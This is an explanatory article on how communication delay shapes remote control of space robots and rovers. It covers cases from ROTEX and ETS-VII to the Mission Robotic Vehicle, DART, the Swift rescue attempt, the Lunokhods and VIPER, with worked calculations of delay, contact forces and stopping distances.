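| Radio path through the relay satellite | 0.5 s |
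| Cables between Japan and New Mexico, about 14,000 km each way | 0.14 s |
| Waiting for the next transmission, one every quarter of a second in each direction | up to 0.5 s |
| Computers and networks | about 5 to 6 s |
| Measured total | 6 to 7 s |

Imaida and colleagues also attribute most of the delay to the computer network on the ground. They thought engineers could cut the total delay to 1 or 2 seconds, or less, while still using the relay. The delay for a robot on the Moon would have been even longer if its signals had gone through the same computers.

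DLR's next arm, ROKVISS, used neither the relay nor the slow ground network. Astronauts mounted it outside the space station in January 2005, with its own antenna for a direct link to Germany. In *DLR's Advanced Telerobotic Concepts and Experiments for On-Orbit Servicing*, Reintsema, Landzettel and Hirzinger report round trips of less than 20 milliseconds. But each contact window lasted only 8 minutes. The relay had given the ETS-VII team about 40 minutes at a time, and they needed 10 of those to start and close the session.

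### Catching a floating object

ROTEX was a small arm with six joints in a closed cell inside Spacelab, the laboratory in the shuttle's cargo bay. It assembled a truss and exchanged a mock replacement part, but its best-known task was catching a floating metal cube, about 2 cm across, while controlled from the ground. The cube's corners were cut off, leaving eight bright triangles on a dark surface that made its rotation easier to track by computer.

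On 3 May 1993, an operator steered the arm by hand until the cameras in its gripper could see the object. Computers near Munich then took over and completed the catch in about 11 seconds. They had to analyse the pictures on the ground because, as Reintsema and colleagues explain, no suitable image-processing hardware had yet been proven in space.

From each picture, the computers estimated where the object was and how it was moving. They compared this with their earlier prediction and used the difference to improve the estimate. They also measured the current round-trip delay, so that they could aim the arm at the place where the object would be when the command arrived. For an object that drifts in a straight line at a constant speed, the calculation is

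predicted position = position in the picture + speed × round-trip delay

The full round-trip delay matters because the picture and the command both arrive late. An object drifting at 1 centimetre a second moves 6 centimetres in 6 seconds. If the estimated speed is wrong by 1 millimetre a second, the gripper will be 6 millimetres off. Misjudging the delay by half a second adds an error of 5 millimetres. The computers also had to allow for arm movements that had been commanded but did not yet show in the pictures, because the cameras moved with the gripper.

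The delay was 6 seconds, and the catch took less time than two round trips of the signal. An operator using move-and-wait would have seen the result of only one movement in that time, and the object would have kept drifting during the wait. Fagerer (1994) notes that people find delayed feedback hard to handle. He writes that scientists made the decisions and steered the arm by hand, while computers interpreted and predicted the object's motion.

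Computers on Earth made most of the automatic decisions in the catch, which DLR calls autonomous. The gripper had nine laser range finders and several force and touch sensors, and onboard software could use the range and force readings to make small corrections. But DLR and Reintsema et al. both describe a control loop for the catch that ran through computers on the ground.

The method suited a floating object because almost nothing disturbed its motion. If the gripper had knocked the object away, the computers would have kept sending the arm to the wrong place until the first pictures of the new motion arrived.

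### How a predictive display works

Human operators can also use prediction. With a predictive display, they steer a simulated arm that responds at once. Suppose a command takes 3 seconds to reach the arm, a picture takes 3 seconds to come back, and the operator wants to place the gripper over a plug.

1. The operator moves the hand controller, and the simulated gripper moves with it. The operator can line it up with the simulated plug in one continuous movement.
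2. The real arm receives the same commands and begins to move 3 seconds later.
3. After 6 seconds, the first pictures of the real movement arrive. If the model is right, they match what the simulation showed 6 seconds earlier.
4. If they do not match, the operator stops and corrects the model.

Some systems draw the simulated arm over the delayed video. This makes errors in the model easier to spot, but Penin and Matsumoto found that a poor match between the two images puts the operator under stress. Most of the systems they reviewed kept the images on separate screens, and operators used the simulation to steer and the video to check.

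ROTEX's simulation also calculated what the gripper's sensors would measure. According to Hirzinger (2015), who led the project, the control loop on the ground used these simulated readings and the loop on board used real ones. An operator could therefore demonstrate in the simulation both a task and the sensor readings it should produce. When the real arm repeated the task, it used its own sensor readings to adjust its movement, so it could complete the task even if a part was slightly out of place.

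Even a small error in the model can do damage if it is not corrected. Suppose the model places a surface 5 millimetres farther away than it really is. When the operator lowers the simulated gripper until it touches the simulated surface, the commands sent to the real gripper take it 5 millimetres too far. If the arm and surface together give way by 1 millimetre for every 10 newtons, they press against each other with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag on Earth. The screen shows a gentle touch, and the operator learns of the mistake only when the data come back. If the model instead places the surface too close, the real gripper stops before reaching it.

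Such errors are hard to avoid in orbit. Penin and Matsumoto point out that space arms are light and flexible, that their gears have some slack, and that temperature changes distort them. The end of the arm may therefore not be where the joint sensors indicate. In *Ground Controlled Robotic Assembly Operations for Space Station Freedom*, Parrish identifies two more sources of error: equipment missing from the model and parts that sway. He warns that a mismatch between the model and the real arm can cause a collision with no warning on the display.

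A perfect model would remove the problem, but it would also let a computer carry out the whole task from a program, without an operator steering. Engineers call this the Roseborough dilemma. In practice, they accept an imperfect model and make the arm compliant, which means its software lets it give way when it meets resistance. If the arm in the example gave way by 1 millimetre for every newton, the same mistake would produce only 5 newtons.

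Operators can also command a force instead of a position. *Truss Deployment by ETS-VII Robot Arm Using Force Control* (Nohmi, Matsumoto and colleagues, 1999) describes how operators used this method to unfold a truss with the ETS-VII arm. They did not have to specify an exact path, and the arm could not press too hard.

### What ETS-VII tested

ETS-VII carried a 2-metre arm on a 2.5-tonne satellite. During two years in orbit, controllers used the arm to inspect equipment, exchange parts, connect a fuel line, and assemble the truss and an antenna. The arm also captured a small companion satellite, although Tohoku University's *Academic Experiments Carried Out on ETS-VII Japanese Flying Space Robot* notes that a half-open docking connector kept the smaller satellite from drifting away.

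When the arm moved, the satellite turned slightly in the opposite direction. Researchers from Tohoku tested arm movements that left the satellite almost undisturbed. Software on board also made some decisions without input from the ground. It blocked the arm if a movement would push the satellite too hard, if the satellite was unsteady or if the communication link failed.

In force-feedback tests by Imaida and colleagues on 22 November 1999, operators in Tsukuba felt the real forces on the arm through a joystick, 6 to 7 seconds late. They pressed on a surface, followed a wavy slope, put a peg into a hole with 0.4 millimetres of clearance, and moved a sliding handle without knowing in advance which way it would slide. They completed three of the four tasks by feel alone, with boards hiding the camera pictures. This was the most surprising result, because many engineers had believed that force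 feedback was of no use beyond a delay of about 1 second unless the forces came from a simulation.

The joystick behaved as if a weak spring connected it to the arm's last reported position. The agency limited the arm to 2 millimetres a second for safety, and at that speed the reported position lagged the arm's true position by about 13 millimetres. When the arm met an obstacle, the reported position stopped changing and the operator felt a growing pull. The joystick could not supply as much damping as the theory required to guarantee stability. The team went ahead after simulations showed that the system would become unstable only if the operator's hand behaved like a mass of more than 1 kg, which they considered unrealistic.

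Force feedback helped with some tasks more than others. With force feedback, operators pressed on the surface more accurately and recognised the slope's shape sooner than with only a graph of the forces. With only the graph, they could not finish the sliding task in the three minutes allowed. But in the peg task, the operator took 15 to 18 seconds with force feedback to notice that the peg had reached the bottom, compared with 5 seconds with only the graph. One trained person did most of the runs, so these differences may partly reflect that person's habits.

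Imaida and colleagues thought a delay of 6 to 7 seconds was impractical for such work. They wanted engineers to find out how much delay a task could tolerate and then build a communication link to match, instead of adapting the task to an existing link.

Loss of contact caused ETS-VII more serious trouble than the delay did. On the third day after launch, before controllers began using the relay, they found the satellite spinning with both Earth sensors switched off. After detecting one fault, its monitoring software had switched to simpler checks, which missed the next. The agency's stations in Japan would not have contact again for more than half a day, but other space agencies lent their antennas, and the controllers reached the satellite after 3 hours.

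### Canadarm2 and Dextre

The space station's main arm, Canadarm2, went into orbit in April 2001. Its builders meant astronauts to operate it from inside the station, where there is almost no delay. Dextre, a smaller two-armed robot for maintenance, followed in 2008. Controllers in Houston and near Montreal now do most of the work with both. In the Canadian Space Agency's *Behind-the-scenes*, an official says that 90% of robotic operations are run from the ground, and the agency notes that Dextre is always controlled from there.

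Moving control to the ground made the delay longer. Before Dextre's launch, Currie and Rochlis reported in *Command and Telemetry Latency Effects on Operator Performance* that a command from the ground could take up to 4.2 seconds to move an arm and that data took about 3.1 seconds to return, a worst-case total of more than 7 seconds. Processing in Mission Control accounted for most of the return time.

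NASA and its Canadian partners accepted the delay in controlling the arms from the ground because astronauts' time is scarce. Currie and Rochlis estimated that replacing one component with Dextre would take about 6 to 17 hours, mainly because the job has so many steps. Even if it took 200 commands, waiting 7 seconds after each would add only about 23 minutes. The ground team can also work while the astronauts sleep, and a member of the Canadian team told SpaceQ that they tend to do so.

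Controllers on the ground follow a script instead of steering the arm continuously. They plan the arm's path and check that it will clear the station, then send a target position. The arm's software works out how to move the joints, and the arm stops when it reaches the target. The controllers compare the joint readings and camera pictures with the plan before they send the next command.

The arm automatically limits how hard it presses, but people make nearly all other decisions, including which task comes next and how to get around an unexpected obstacle. This usually works because a stopped arm can hold its load until they have worked out what to do.

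A cargo ship waiting for the arm to capture it is different because it keeps drifting. The station's crew therefore takes control of time-critical manoeuvres, such as capturing spacecraft and moving astronauts during spacewalks, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Robotics Mission Control Centre*. The delay matters here, but the solution has been to use a person who is closer rather than automate the decision.

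Canadarm2 recently needed astronauts to repair it on site. According to NASA's *U.S. Spacewalk 95* (2026), one of its wrist joints failed on 27 May 2026; the motor drew too much current and the arm did not move as expected. Jessica Meir and Chris Williams replaced the joint on 30 June in a spacewalk of 7 hours and 20 minutes, the arm's fourth repair since 2001. Controllers on the ground then switched the arm back on and planned a week of test movements, according to FOX 5 DC's *ISS spacewalk* (2026). After the first checks, NASA (2026) reported that the arm was working well. SpaceQ later described it as "freshly maintained", with years of work ahead.

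### A crash with less than a second of delay

On 25 June 1997, the cosmonaut Vasily Tsibliyev, aboard the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed cargo ship, Progress M-34, towards the station. He used two joysticks and a picture from a camera on the ship. The ship responded in less than a second, much sooner than ROTEX or ETS-VII, but it approached too fast, missed the docking port and hit the Spektr module. Air began to leak, and the crew had to seal off the module.

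Tsibliyev had no reliable measurement of the ship's distance or speed. The flight was a test of manual docking, and controllers had switched off the ship's radar because they suspected it had disturbed the camera picture during a failed attempt in March. Tsibliyev had to judge the distance from the size of Mir on his screen, where the station was hard to see against the clouds below. His two crewmates looked for the ship through the windows but did not see it until it was close.

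A cargo ship brakes slowly, so a pilot who misjudges its speed may notice too late to stop it. If a ship approaches at 3 metres per second and its thrusters slow it by 3 centimetres per second every second, it needs 100 seconds and 150 metres to stop. A one-second delay would add only 3 metres to that distance.

Russian investigators at first blamed the crew, chiefly for braking too late. Later analyses put more of the blame on the test's planning, which had left Tsibliyev without range data or recent practice. The remote-control system had already docked a Progress in 1994, after the automatic system failed. Less than two months after the crash, cosmonauts used it to dock the next cargo ship to Mir. Crews on the International Space Station still had it as a backup in 2026.

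## Repairing satellites in geostationary orbit

No astronaut has visited a satellite in geostationary orbit, so controllers cannot hand a difficult capture to a nearby crew the way the space station's controllers do. A signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up and back at the speed of light. The work is easier than in low orbit in one respect, because the satellite is always in view of the same ground station and controllers do not have to fit a repair into ten-minute passes.

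The American company Northrop Grumman launched the Mission Robotic Vehicle (MRV) on 21 July 2026, and it is now on its way to geostationary orbit. The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) developed the vehicle's two robot arms for DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites*, named after the programme (RSGS), sets a goal of dozens of operations over several years. The vehicle needs about a year to reach its working orbit, according to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026). The same rocket carried three Mission Extension Pods, small propulsion units with fuel for up to eight years.

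The MRV has not serviced anything yet. In August 2026, Scientific American's *Robotic rescue missions are sparking a spaceflight revolution* reported that it was heading for Optus D3, a communications satellite nearly 17 years old that covers Australia and New Zealand. The MRV's 3-metre arms are to attach a pod that would keep the satellite working for at least six more years. Two Intelsat satellites come next.

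### Who controls each phase

William Vincent, who manages the RSGS programme at NRL, says in Communications of the ACM's *Space Robots Prepare to Grapple and Repair Satellites in Orbit* that people on the ground control most of the mission. He says the final grapple, in which an arm takes hold of the other satellite, has to be autonomous because of the communication delay.

The servicing spacecraft and its client satellite both travel at about 3 km per second, but by the time the servicer uses its arms, they move relative to each other at less than 1 centimetre per second. To help prevent collisions, onboard software measures the client's position and orientation and uses models of both spacecraft to calculate the clearance between them. Operators on the ground also watch, in what Vincent calls near-real time.

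If something looks wrong, stopping is a better option here than in low orbit. Suppose the servicer halts 10 metres directly below its client and shuts off its thrusters. Gravity is slightly stronger at the lower height, so the servicer begins to fall away with an acceleration of

a = 3n²x

where x is the difference in height and n is the orbital rate in radians per second. In geostationary orbit, it takes about an hour to drift the first metre. At 400 km, where a spacecraft circles the Earth more than 15 times as often, it takes less than four minutes. Controllers of a geostationary servicer therefore have time to discuss a problem.

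A communication delay of a few seconds makes no difference to inspecting a client satellite or planning its repair. The servicer's cameras show people the satellite's condition before anything touches it, and engineers then plan the arm's movements at a workstation on the ground. The engineers run every motion command through a simulator before sending it, as Cage (2022) explains in *NRL Engineers Ready Innovative Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites (RSGS) Payload*.

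Operators check that all systems are working, then send a command that starts the whole grapple sequence. The software then lines up the tool, detects contact and secures the grip. The tool usually has to grip something that nobody designed for the purpose. In a statement before the launch, quoted by Spaceflight Now, NRL roboticist Glen Henshaw explained that every satellite has a sturdy ring or set of bolt holes where its rocket held it. One of the MRV's tools grips that ring. Another fits a special fixture that owners can mount on new satellites.

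Once the arm grips the satellite firmly, the two spacecraft no longer drift apart, and the arm can stop and wait, as Canadarm2 does. Vincent names only the grapple as requiring autonomy, so people presumably command the steps of a repair from the ground, while software limits the contact forces.

Releasing a satellite is easier than grappling it because any small error in speed carries the two spacecraft apart instead of together. People can choose when to release it, check that the tool has opened, and then order the servicer to back away.

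### Why a quarter of a second matters

Two spacecraft approaching each other at 1 centimetre a second move 2.4 millimetres closer in the time light takes to travel from Earth to geostationary orbit and back. A gripper with a few millimetres to spare could tolerate that, but the delay becomes a problem once the spacecraft touch.

Suppose each spacecraft has a mass of 2,000 kg and the contact behaves like a spring with a stiffness K of 1,000,000 newtons per metre. Because both can move, the collision behaves like a single body hitting a fixed spring, with an effective mass M of

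M = (2,000 × 2,000) / (2,000 + 2,000) = 1,000 kg

At the moment of greatest force, the spring has absorbed all the energy of their relative motion, so F²/(2K) = ½Mv². The peak force and the time needed to reach it are

F = v√(KM) = 316 newtons

t = (π/2)√(M/K) = 0.05 seconds

The contact force at first rises by 10 newtons every millisecond. After a tenth of a second, the spring has pushed the spacecraft apart, and the client is floating away at up to 1 centimetre a second. The first picture of the touch reaches Earth 0.12 seconds after it happens, when the contact is already over. At that top speed, the gap would be 1.4 millimetres when the command to close the gripper arrived, even if the operator responded instantly. With another two seconds for processing and human reaction, it would be slightly more than 2 centimetres.

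A real arm bends, which softens the blow and makes it last longer. Engineers exploit the same effect deliberately, with software.

### Steering by camera

In visual servoing, a computer uses camera pictures to steer the arm. In each picture, it finds a known feature, such as the ring, calculates how far the tool is from where it should be, and moves the arm to remove part of the error. Each new picture shows the remaining error, so a slightly misaligned camera or an arm that bends matters less than it would if the arm followed a fixed path.

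If the tool starts 20 millimetres to one side and each correction halves the error, five corrections reduce it to about 0.6 millimetres. The total time depends on how long the computer waits for the result of each correction.

| Where the pictures are processed | Time per correction | Time for five | Distance closed at 1 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the servicer, ten pictures a second | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 cm |
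| On Earth, with no delay except light time | 0.24 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 cm |
| On Earth, with a 6-second loop like ROTEX's | 6 s | 30 s | 30 cm |

Computers on Earth could line up the tool if the link were fast enough, but over a slow link they would have to begin much farther out and predict the client's motion, as ROTEX's computers did.

The MRV does this work on board. Vincent notes that its vision system uses no machine learning. Engineers wrote the method for finding the ring themselves, which suits a job where they know in advance what the camera should look for. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Robotic satellite-servicing vehicle and life-extension spacecraft launched by Northrop Grumman*, the company mentions "artificial intelligence-enabled operations" only as a future use of the vehicle.

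### Yielding to contact

Cameras help little once the tool touches the ring, because the force can become dangerous before the picture changes visibly. In the example above, the force reaches its peak of 316 newtons with only 0.3 millimetres of movement. The MRV's arms therefore carry force and torque sensors, and at contact the software switches on compliance control, which makes the arm yield.

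A simple version moves the arm's target position back by 1 millimetre for every newton the sensor measures. The arm then behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, although the metal is as rigid as before. The same two spacecraft would meet quite differently:

| | Stiff contact | Compliant arm |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | 1,000,000 N/m | 1,000 N/m |
| Peak force | 316 N | 10 N |
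| Time to peak force | 0.05 s | 1.6 s |
| Movement before the spacecraft stop closing | 0.3 mm | 10 mm |
| Time until they separate, if nothing holds them | 0.1 s | 3.1 s |

The compliant arm gives the gripper about three seconds to close instead of a tenth of a second. The software can also add damping, so that the arm absorbs the motion instead of pushing the client away again. But the arm needs room to move back, and a very soft arm holds its position poorly. The MRV's software also controls the grapple tool during contact so that the tool ends up firmly attached.

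A computer on Earth could not make the arm yield in time. By the rule for delayed steering, a correction takes 2.7 times the delay, so a correction through Earth takes at least 0.65 seconds, while the stiff contact lasts only 0.1 seconds. A controller on the arm with a delay of 1 millisecond can make the correction in less than 3 milliseconds.

### Testing weightless contact on the ground

NRL had to test these methods under gravity. Cage describes a mock client mounted on a sled that floats on a thin layer of air, so that it slides away when the arm pushes it, much as a satellite would. The tests represented clients from 75 to 3,000 kg. A light client is harder to hold because the same push sends it away faster, while a heavy one brings more energy to the contact at a given speed.

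A sled on a flat table can slide and turn but cannot rise or tip. Engineers therefore check a computer model against the measured forces, then use the model to simulate the full motion in orbit. The Naval Research Laboratory built the Mission Robotic Vehicle's arms to carry their own weight on Earth, which many space arms cannot do, so it could test the flight design directly.

The laboratory tested the vision software on real pictures taken under varied lighting and temperatures. Recorded pictures alone cannot test visual servoing, because every movement of the arm changes the camera's view. NRL therefore also built a simulation that draws a new picture after each movement and feeds it back to the flight software. The simulation can reveal an arm that keeps overshooting, even if the software reads every picture correctly.

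*NRL Completes Development of Robotics Capable of Servicing Satellites* (Pasquini, 2024) reports that the finished equipment also passed tests of both control methods in a vacuum chamber, across the range of temperatures expected in orbit. Checkout and calibration in space will come before any servicing. These tests of the methods are thorough, but they are weaker evidence about surprises on a particular client satellite, such as damaged insulation or a part missing from the drawings, which is one reason for people to inspect the satellite first.

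### Two dockings without arms

Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles have docked with two geostationary satellites. MEV-1 docked with Intelsat 901 in February 2020, about 300 km above geostationary orbit, where an accident would not have endangered working satellites. In April 2021, MEV-2 docked with Intelsat 10-02 in geostationary orbit itself while the satellite was still serving customers. Scientific American describes both missions as successful rescues.

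The MEVs have no arms. Each pushed a probe into its client's main engine, expanded the tip behind the narrowest part and pulled the two spacecraft together. The engine nozzle's funnel shape helped guide the probe. During the approach, onboard software steered using cameras and laser measurements, and controllers on the ground decided when the vehicle could move from one holding point to the next. After docking, each MEV stayed attached and steered for its client.

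The MEV dockings show that this division of control can work at geostationary distance. The MRV faces a harder test, because an MEV has to make one connection and hold it, while the MRV's arm must also handle tools and parts without damaging anything around them.

### DART: autonomy without a way to intervene

NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) spacecraft failed despite having a much shorter signal path. (A later asteroid mission reused the acronym.) It went into low orbit on 15 April 2005 to approach MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite, and manoeuvre around it without human help.

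DART's main satellite-navigation receiver measured the spacecraft's speed with an error of about 0.6 metres a second. The onboard software detected that its estimates and measurements disagreed, but it repeatedly restarted the calculation from the faulty measurements. The spacecraft kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that were partly imaginary. It also missed the point at which a close-range sensor should have begun to measure the distance to the target.

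About 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission, DART hit MUBLCOM. A few minutes later, it ran low on propellant and began to withdraw. NASA's investigators found that just before the collision, its software estimated that the target was 130 metres away and receding at 0.3 metres a second, but DART was closing on it at 1.5 metres a second. The collision-avoidance software did not prevent the collision because it relied on the same bad estimates. Neither spacecraft suffered serious damage.

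Controllers noticed the navigation errors and excessive propellant use during DART's approach, but they could not intervene because the spacecraft had no means of receiving commands in flight. NASA had left out the command link to demonstrate full autonomy, not because of signal delay. Short contact windows would have limited what controllers could do, but even one command to back away might have saved the mission.

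The MRV's collision avoidance also depends on measurements of the client's relative position, so an error in them could cause it to fail too. Its operators can still intervene, however. If the tool is a metre from the ring and closing at 1 centimetre a second, they have 100 seconds before contact. If the signal delay and an operator's reaction take 7 seconds in total, the tool will move 7 centimetres before an order to stop arrives. The order would therefore arrive in time if the operators noticed the problem when the tool was more than 7 centimetres plus its braking distance from the ring.

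### The attempt to save Swift

In 2026, NASA and the American company Katalyst Space tried to capture the Swift telescope, a satellite in low orbit that was not designed for servicing. Swift had studied gamma-ray bursts since 2004, but increased solar activity had expanded the upper atmosphere, and drag was lowering the telescope's orbit. Katalyst built a robotic spacecraft called LINK in less than a year to grip the telescope and raise it to about 600 km.

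*NASA readies mission to reverse the Swift observatory's skyfall* (Hadhazy, 2026) describes a plan for LINK to approach and capture Swift autonomously, with a small laser scanner on each of its three arms. People would first decide where it should grip. "Nobody took a picture of the backside of Swift before it launched", said Katalyst's chief executive, Ghonhee Lee, so LINK would fly around the telescope and photograph it. According to NASA's *The Cast*, Katalyst had identified several possible grab points and would check them with the Swift team before going further.

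LINK launched on 3 July but did not reach that stage. Smith (2026) reports in *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* that after about a week, a power switch failed for one of its reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft by spinning the other way. Later in July, a thruster valve stopped responding and LINK began to spin. A second power switch then failed, leaving it with one working wheel out of three.

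In The Space Review's *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure*, Lee attributed the first failure to an interaction between the software, guidance system and hardware that overheated the power electronics, which had not happened in ground tests. The spin then disrupted the radio link. Ars Technica's *Here's how engineers plan to save the satellite* (2026) describes engineers diagnosing the problem through sporadic contact with a spacecraft just over 200 miles up. They regained control but used so much propellant that LINK could no longer raise Swift by a useful amount.

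NASA and Katalyst called off the capture on 19 August. LINK later unfolded all three arms, fired its main thrusters and came within 12 to 15 km of the telescope (Dinner, *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory*, 2026). Swift burned up over Indonesia on 4 November (Smith, *Farewell Swift*, 2026). The failure is a warning about building a servicer so quickly, but it is no evidence about autonomous capture, because LINK never came close enough to attempt one.

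### Distance or the speed of contact?

LINK's planned capture of Swift helps to separate the effect of distance from the effect of contact. LINK had a mass of 425 kg and Swift 1,470 kg, so their effective mass was about 330 kg. With the same stiff contact as in the earlier example, they would have bounced apart in 0.06 seconds. Even over a direct link with Kontur-2's 25-millisecond round trip, a computer on the ground would have needed about 0.07 seconds to relieve most of the force without overshooting.

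Even a pilot aboard the servicer would react too slowly to a stiff contact, since human reaction time is around 0.2 seconds. The servicer therefore has to respond on its own, however close the operator is. Engineers can leave the response to software or to a part that gives way by itself.

Delay matters more in the metres before contact. At 1 centimetre a second, a person nearby has plenty of time to steer, and crews on the space station capture drifting cargo ships under manual control. A person on Earth might manage it too if the total delay stayed close to a quarter of a second, but a delay of several seconds would make it hard to follow a client that is drifting sideways or turning. So Vincent's explanation holds for lining up the tool, as long as the delay includes the time added by equipment on the ground. The contact itself would still need automation even if the operator were closer.

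The cost of labour probably played little part. James Shoemaker, who runs RSGS at DARPA, told Scientific American that geostationary orbit offers about 20 to 25 servicing opportunities a year. With so few jobs, on satellites that cost $150 million or more, operators can spend days preparing for a grapple that lasts a few minutes. Constant supervision would be a burden at Turyshev's orbital data centre, with its 400 or so operations a year. He wants no more than about one in a thousand of them to require outside help after the robots have tried to recover by themselves.

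## Driving and building on the Moon from Earth

A person on Earth can still drive a vehicle on the Moon by watching the pictures it sends back and moving a joystick. A radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to make the round trip, and a rover on firm ground can usually stop and wait. In practice the delay is longer, and drivers also have trouble seeing what lies ahead.

### The Lunokhods

The Soviet Union drove two rovers on the Moon, Lunokhod 1 from November 1970 and Lunokhod 2 from January 1973. Spaceflight Histories describes two five-man crews, drawn from the missile defence corps, who swapped every two hours. One man drove with a joystick, while the others navigated, operated the antenna, monitored the rover's systems and commanded the crew. They practised on a 120-by-70-metre site with 54 craters and about 160 rocks.

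The driver saw still frames instead of moving video. A new frame arrived every 7 to 20 seconds, and EBSCO's *Soviet Rover Lunokhod 1 Lands on the Moon* gives 20 seconds for Lunokhod 1 while it was moving. If a rock came into view just after one frame, the driver had to wait for the next to see it, so almost 23 seconds could pass before a command to stop took effect. The rovers had two speeds, roughly 1 and 2 km/h. At the lower speed, a rover covered 0.7 metres during the signal's round trip, but more than 6 metres in 23 seconds.

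The rover had one automatic emergency response, which was to brake on a slope steeper than 45 degrees and hold until the crew could steer it away.

Lunokhod 1 drove slightly over 10 km in eleven lunar days, each about a month long, according to LROC's *Lunokhod 1*. Lunokhod 2 drove about 39 km in less than five months. This remained the record for a rover on another world until NASA's Opportunity passed it on Mars in 2014, according to the Planetary Society's *Trundling Across the Moon*. Signal travel time was the same for both Lunokhods, so it cannot explain why the second drove almost four times as far in less than half the time. The crews had more experience by then, and Lunokhod 2 had an extra, higher camera that gave the driver a better view.

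A driving error probably contributed to the end of Lunokhod 2. By the usual account, the rover entered a crater in May 1973 with its lid open, and the lid scraped soil off the crater wall. When the controllers closed the lid, the soil fell onto the rover's radiator, and the rover overheated. A driver with a live picture might have avoided the wall. A shorter delay would not have helped with the decision to close the lid, because the controllers had time to think before they did it, but a camera that showed them the soil might have helped.

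### Blind distance

A rover keeps moving while its driver waits to see the effect of a command. The distance it covers in that time is its blind distance:

blind distance = speed × round-trip delay

At 1 metre a second with an 8-second delay, the rover travels 8 metres blind. The driver also needs time to react, and the rover needs room to brake. Let R be the distance at which the driver can first recognise a hazard, v the speed, D the round-trip delay, P the reaction time and a the rate of braking. The rover stops in time if

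v(D + P) + v²/(2a) ≤ R

The table gives the highest speed that meets this condition if the driver recognises a hazard 10 metres away and reacts in 2 seconds. The speeds are based on an assumed braking rate of half a metre per second every second, which is low because wheels grip poorly in the Moon's weak gravity.

| Round-trip delay | Speed limit | Blind distance | Distance while the driver reacts | Braking distance |
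|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 km/h | 0 m | 4.6 m | 5.4 m |
| 2.6 s | 5.8 km/h | 4.2 m | 3.2 m | 2.6 m |
| 4 s | 4.9 km/h | 5.4 m | 2.7 m | 1.8 m |
| 8 s | 3.3 km/h | 7.3 m | 1.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 10 s | 2.8 km/h | 7.8 m | 1.6 m | 0.6 m |

Waiting for the next picture also counts as delay. With one frame every 20 seconds, the speed limit is 1.4 km/h, which is between the Lunokhods' two speeds.

A camera's rated range is a poor guide to R. Near the Moon's south pole, where NASA wants to build a base, the Sun stays close to the horizon and casts long shadows, so a driver may not recognise a crater until the rover is almost there. If R drops to 5 metres, the speed limit at an 8-second delay falls from 3.3 to 1.7 km/h.

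The formula applies to a rover that keeps going until someone tells it to stop. Drivers can instead check the next few metres in a still picture and send the rover to a point within that stretch, where it stops by itself. As long as the rover follows the intended path, it stays on ground they have checked, regardless of the delay.

### VIPER: a few metres per command

NASA plans to drive its next Moon rover, VIPER (Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover), from Earth as it searches for water ice near the south pole. Terry Fong, the mission's lead driver, gives a round-trip delay of 6 to 10 seconds in *Rover Design and Mission Operations* (2025). Light travel time accounts for 2.6 seconds of that, leaving 3.4 to 7.4 seconds for everything else.

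Much of the extra delay probably comes from the antennas and computers on Earth. According to OSGeo's *VIPER Map Server; map data aggregation for NASA lunar missions*, all of VIPER's data will pass through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system for communicating with distant spacecraft. Litaker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, report that NASA's communications planners raised their estimate of the delay for another Moon rover from 4 seconds to between 6 and 8. They attribute the increase to the network, which was designed for slow exchanges with places such as Mars. NASA had expected a similar delay during Apollo. *Remote Control and Navigation Tests for Application to Long-Range Lunar Surface Exploration*, which examined whether people on Earth could drive the Apollo rover after the astronauts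 had left, assumed a round-trip delay of about 6 seconds.

A driver, a co-driver, a navigator and a scientist will work side by side, in a cycle that takes about five minutes:

1. They check the rover's condition and position.
2. Computers on Earth turn its pictures into a map of hazards, and the team looks for dangers that the map may miss.
3. The driver chooses the next point, usually 4 to 8 metres away, and the others check the choice.
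4. The rover drives there under its own control. Any of the other three can call for a halt.
5. The rover takes the pictures for the next cycle.

*Lunar science real-time operations and mission systems integration definitions and practices* (Mirmalek, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly wider range of 2 to 8 metres per command. At its top speed of 20 centimetres a second, VIPER would travel 2 metres during a 10-second delay, so an order to halt could still stop it partway through most drives.

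NASA explains that the short communication delay allows some of the VIPER rover's software to run at mission control, where computers have more power and storage. People and machines on Earth can therefore make decisions that the rover would have to make itself if the delay were longer.

The delay will take up only about 7% of each cycle. Driving 5 metres at top speed takes 25 seconds, and two exchanges with Earth at the full 10 seconds each take another 20. That leaves more than four minutes for taking pictures, making the map and deciding what to do. Fong expects an average speed of 0.8 centimetres a second.

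The team cannot stop VIPER indefinitely, because the rover runs on solar power. Shadows at the south pole move at up to 1.8 centimetres a second, more than twice the rover's planned average speed, and its batteries allow nine hours of work in the dark. That is enough time for the drivers to discuss a problem, but far less than the two weeks for which JPL expects a spacecraft to look after itself.

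NASA cancelled VIPER in July 2024, when the rover was already complete, and revived the mission the following year. Xinhua's *美航空航天局公布月球车最新研发进展及任务规划* (2026) reports that the rover was in final tests in Houston in October and that a Blue Origin lander is to deliver it in 2027. The drive team has rehearsed its method in simulations but has not yet used it on the Moon.

### How much a few seconds slow a driver down

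In *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2018), Mellinkoff, Bailey and colleagues used a small rover at the University of Colorado to measure the effect of a Moon-like delay. They scattered 132 painted rocks over a crater-like site. For each search, an operator in a tent, seeing only the rover's video, had to find a rock with a particular colour and symbol. The two operators had practised until their times stopped improving. Each made 22 searches with a delay of at most 0.4 seconds, about what an astronaut in a station near the Moon would have, and 22 with a delay of 2.6 seconds.

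The average search took 188 seconds with the short delay and 470 with the long one, an increase of 150%. At 2.8 seconds per move-and-wait pause, the extra 282 seconds correspond to about 100 pauses per search, which is plausible for someone who has to turn the rover and its camera repeatedly. However, two operators are too few to show much about how people differ.

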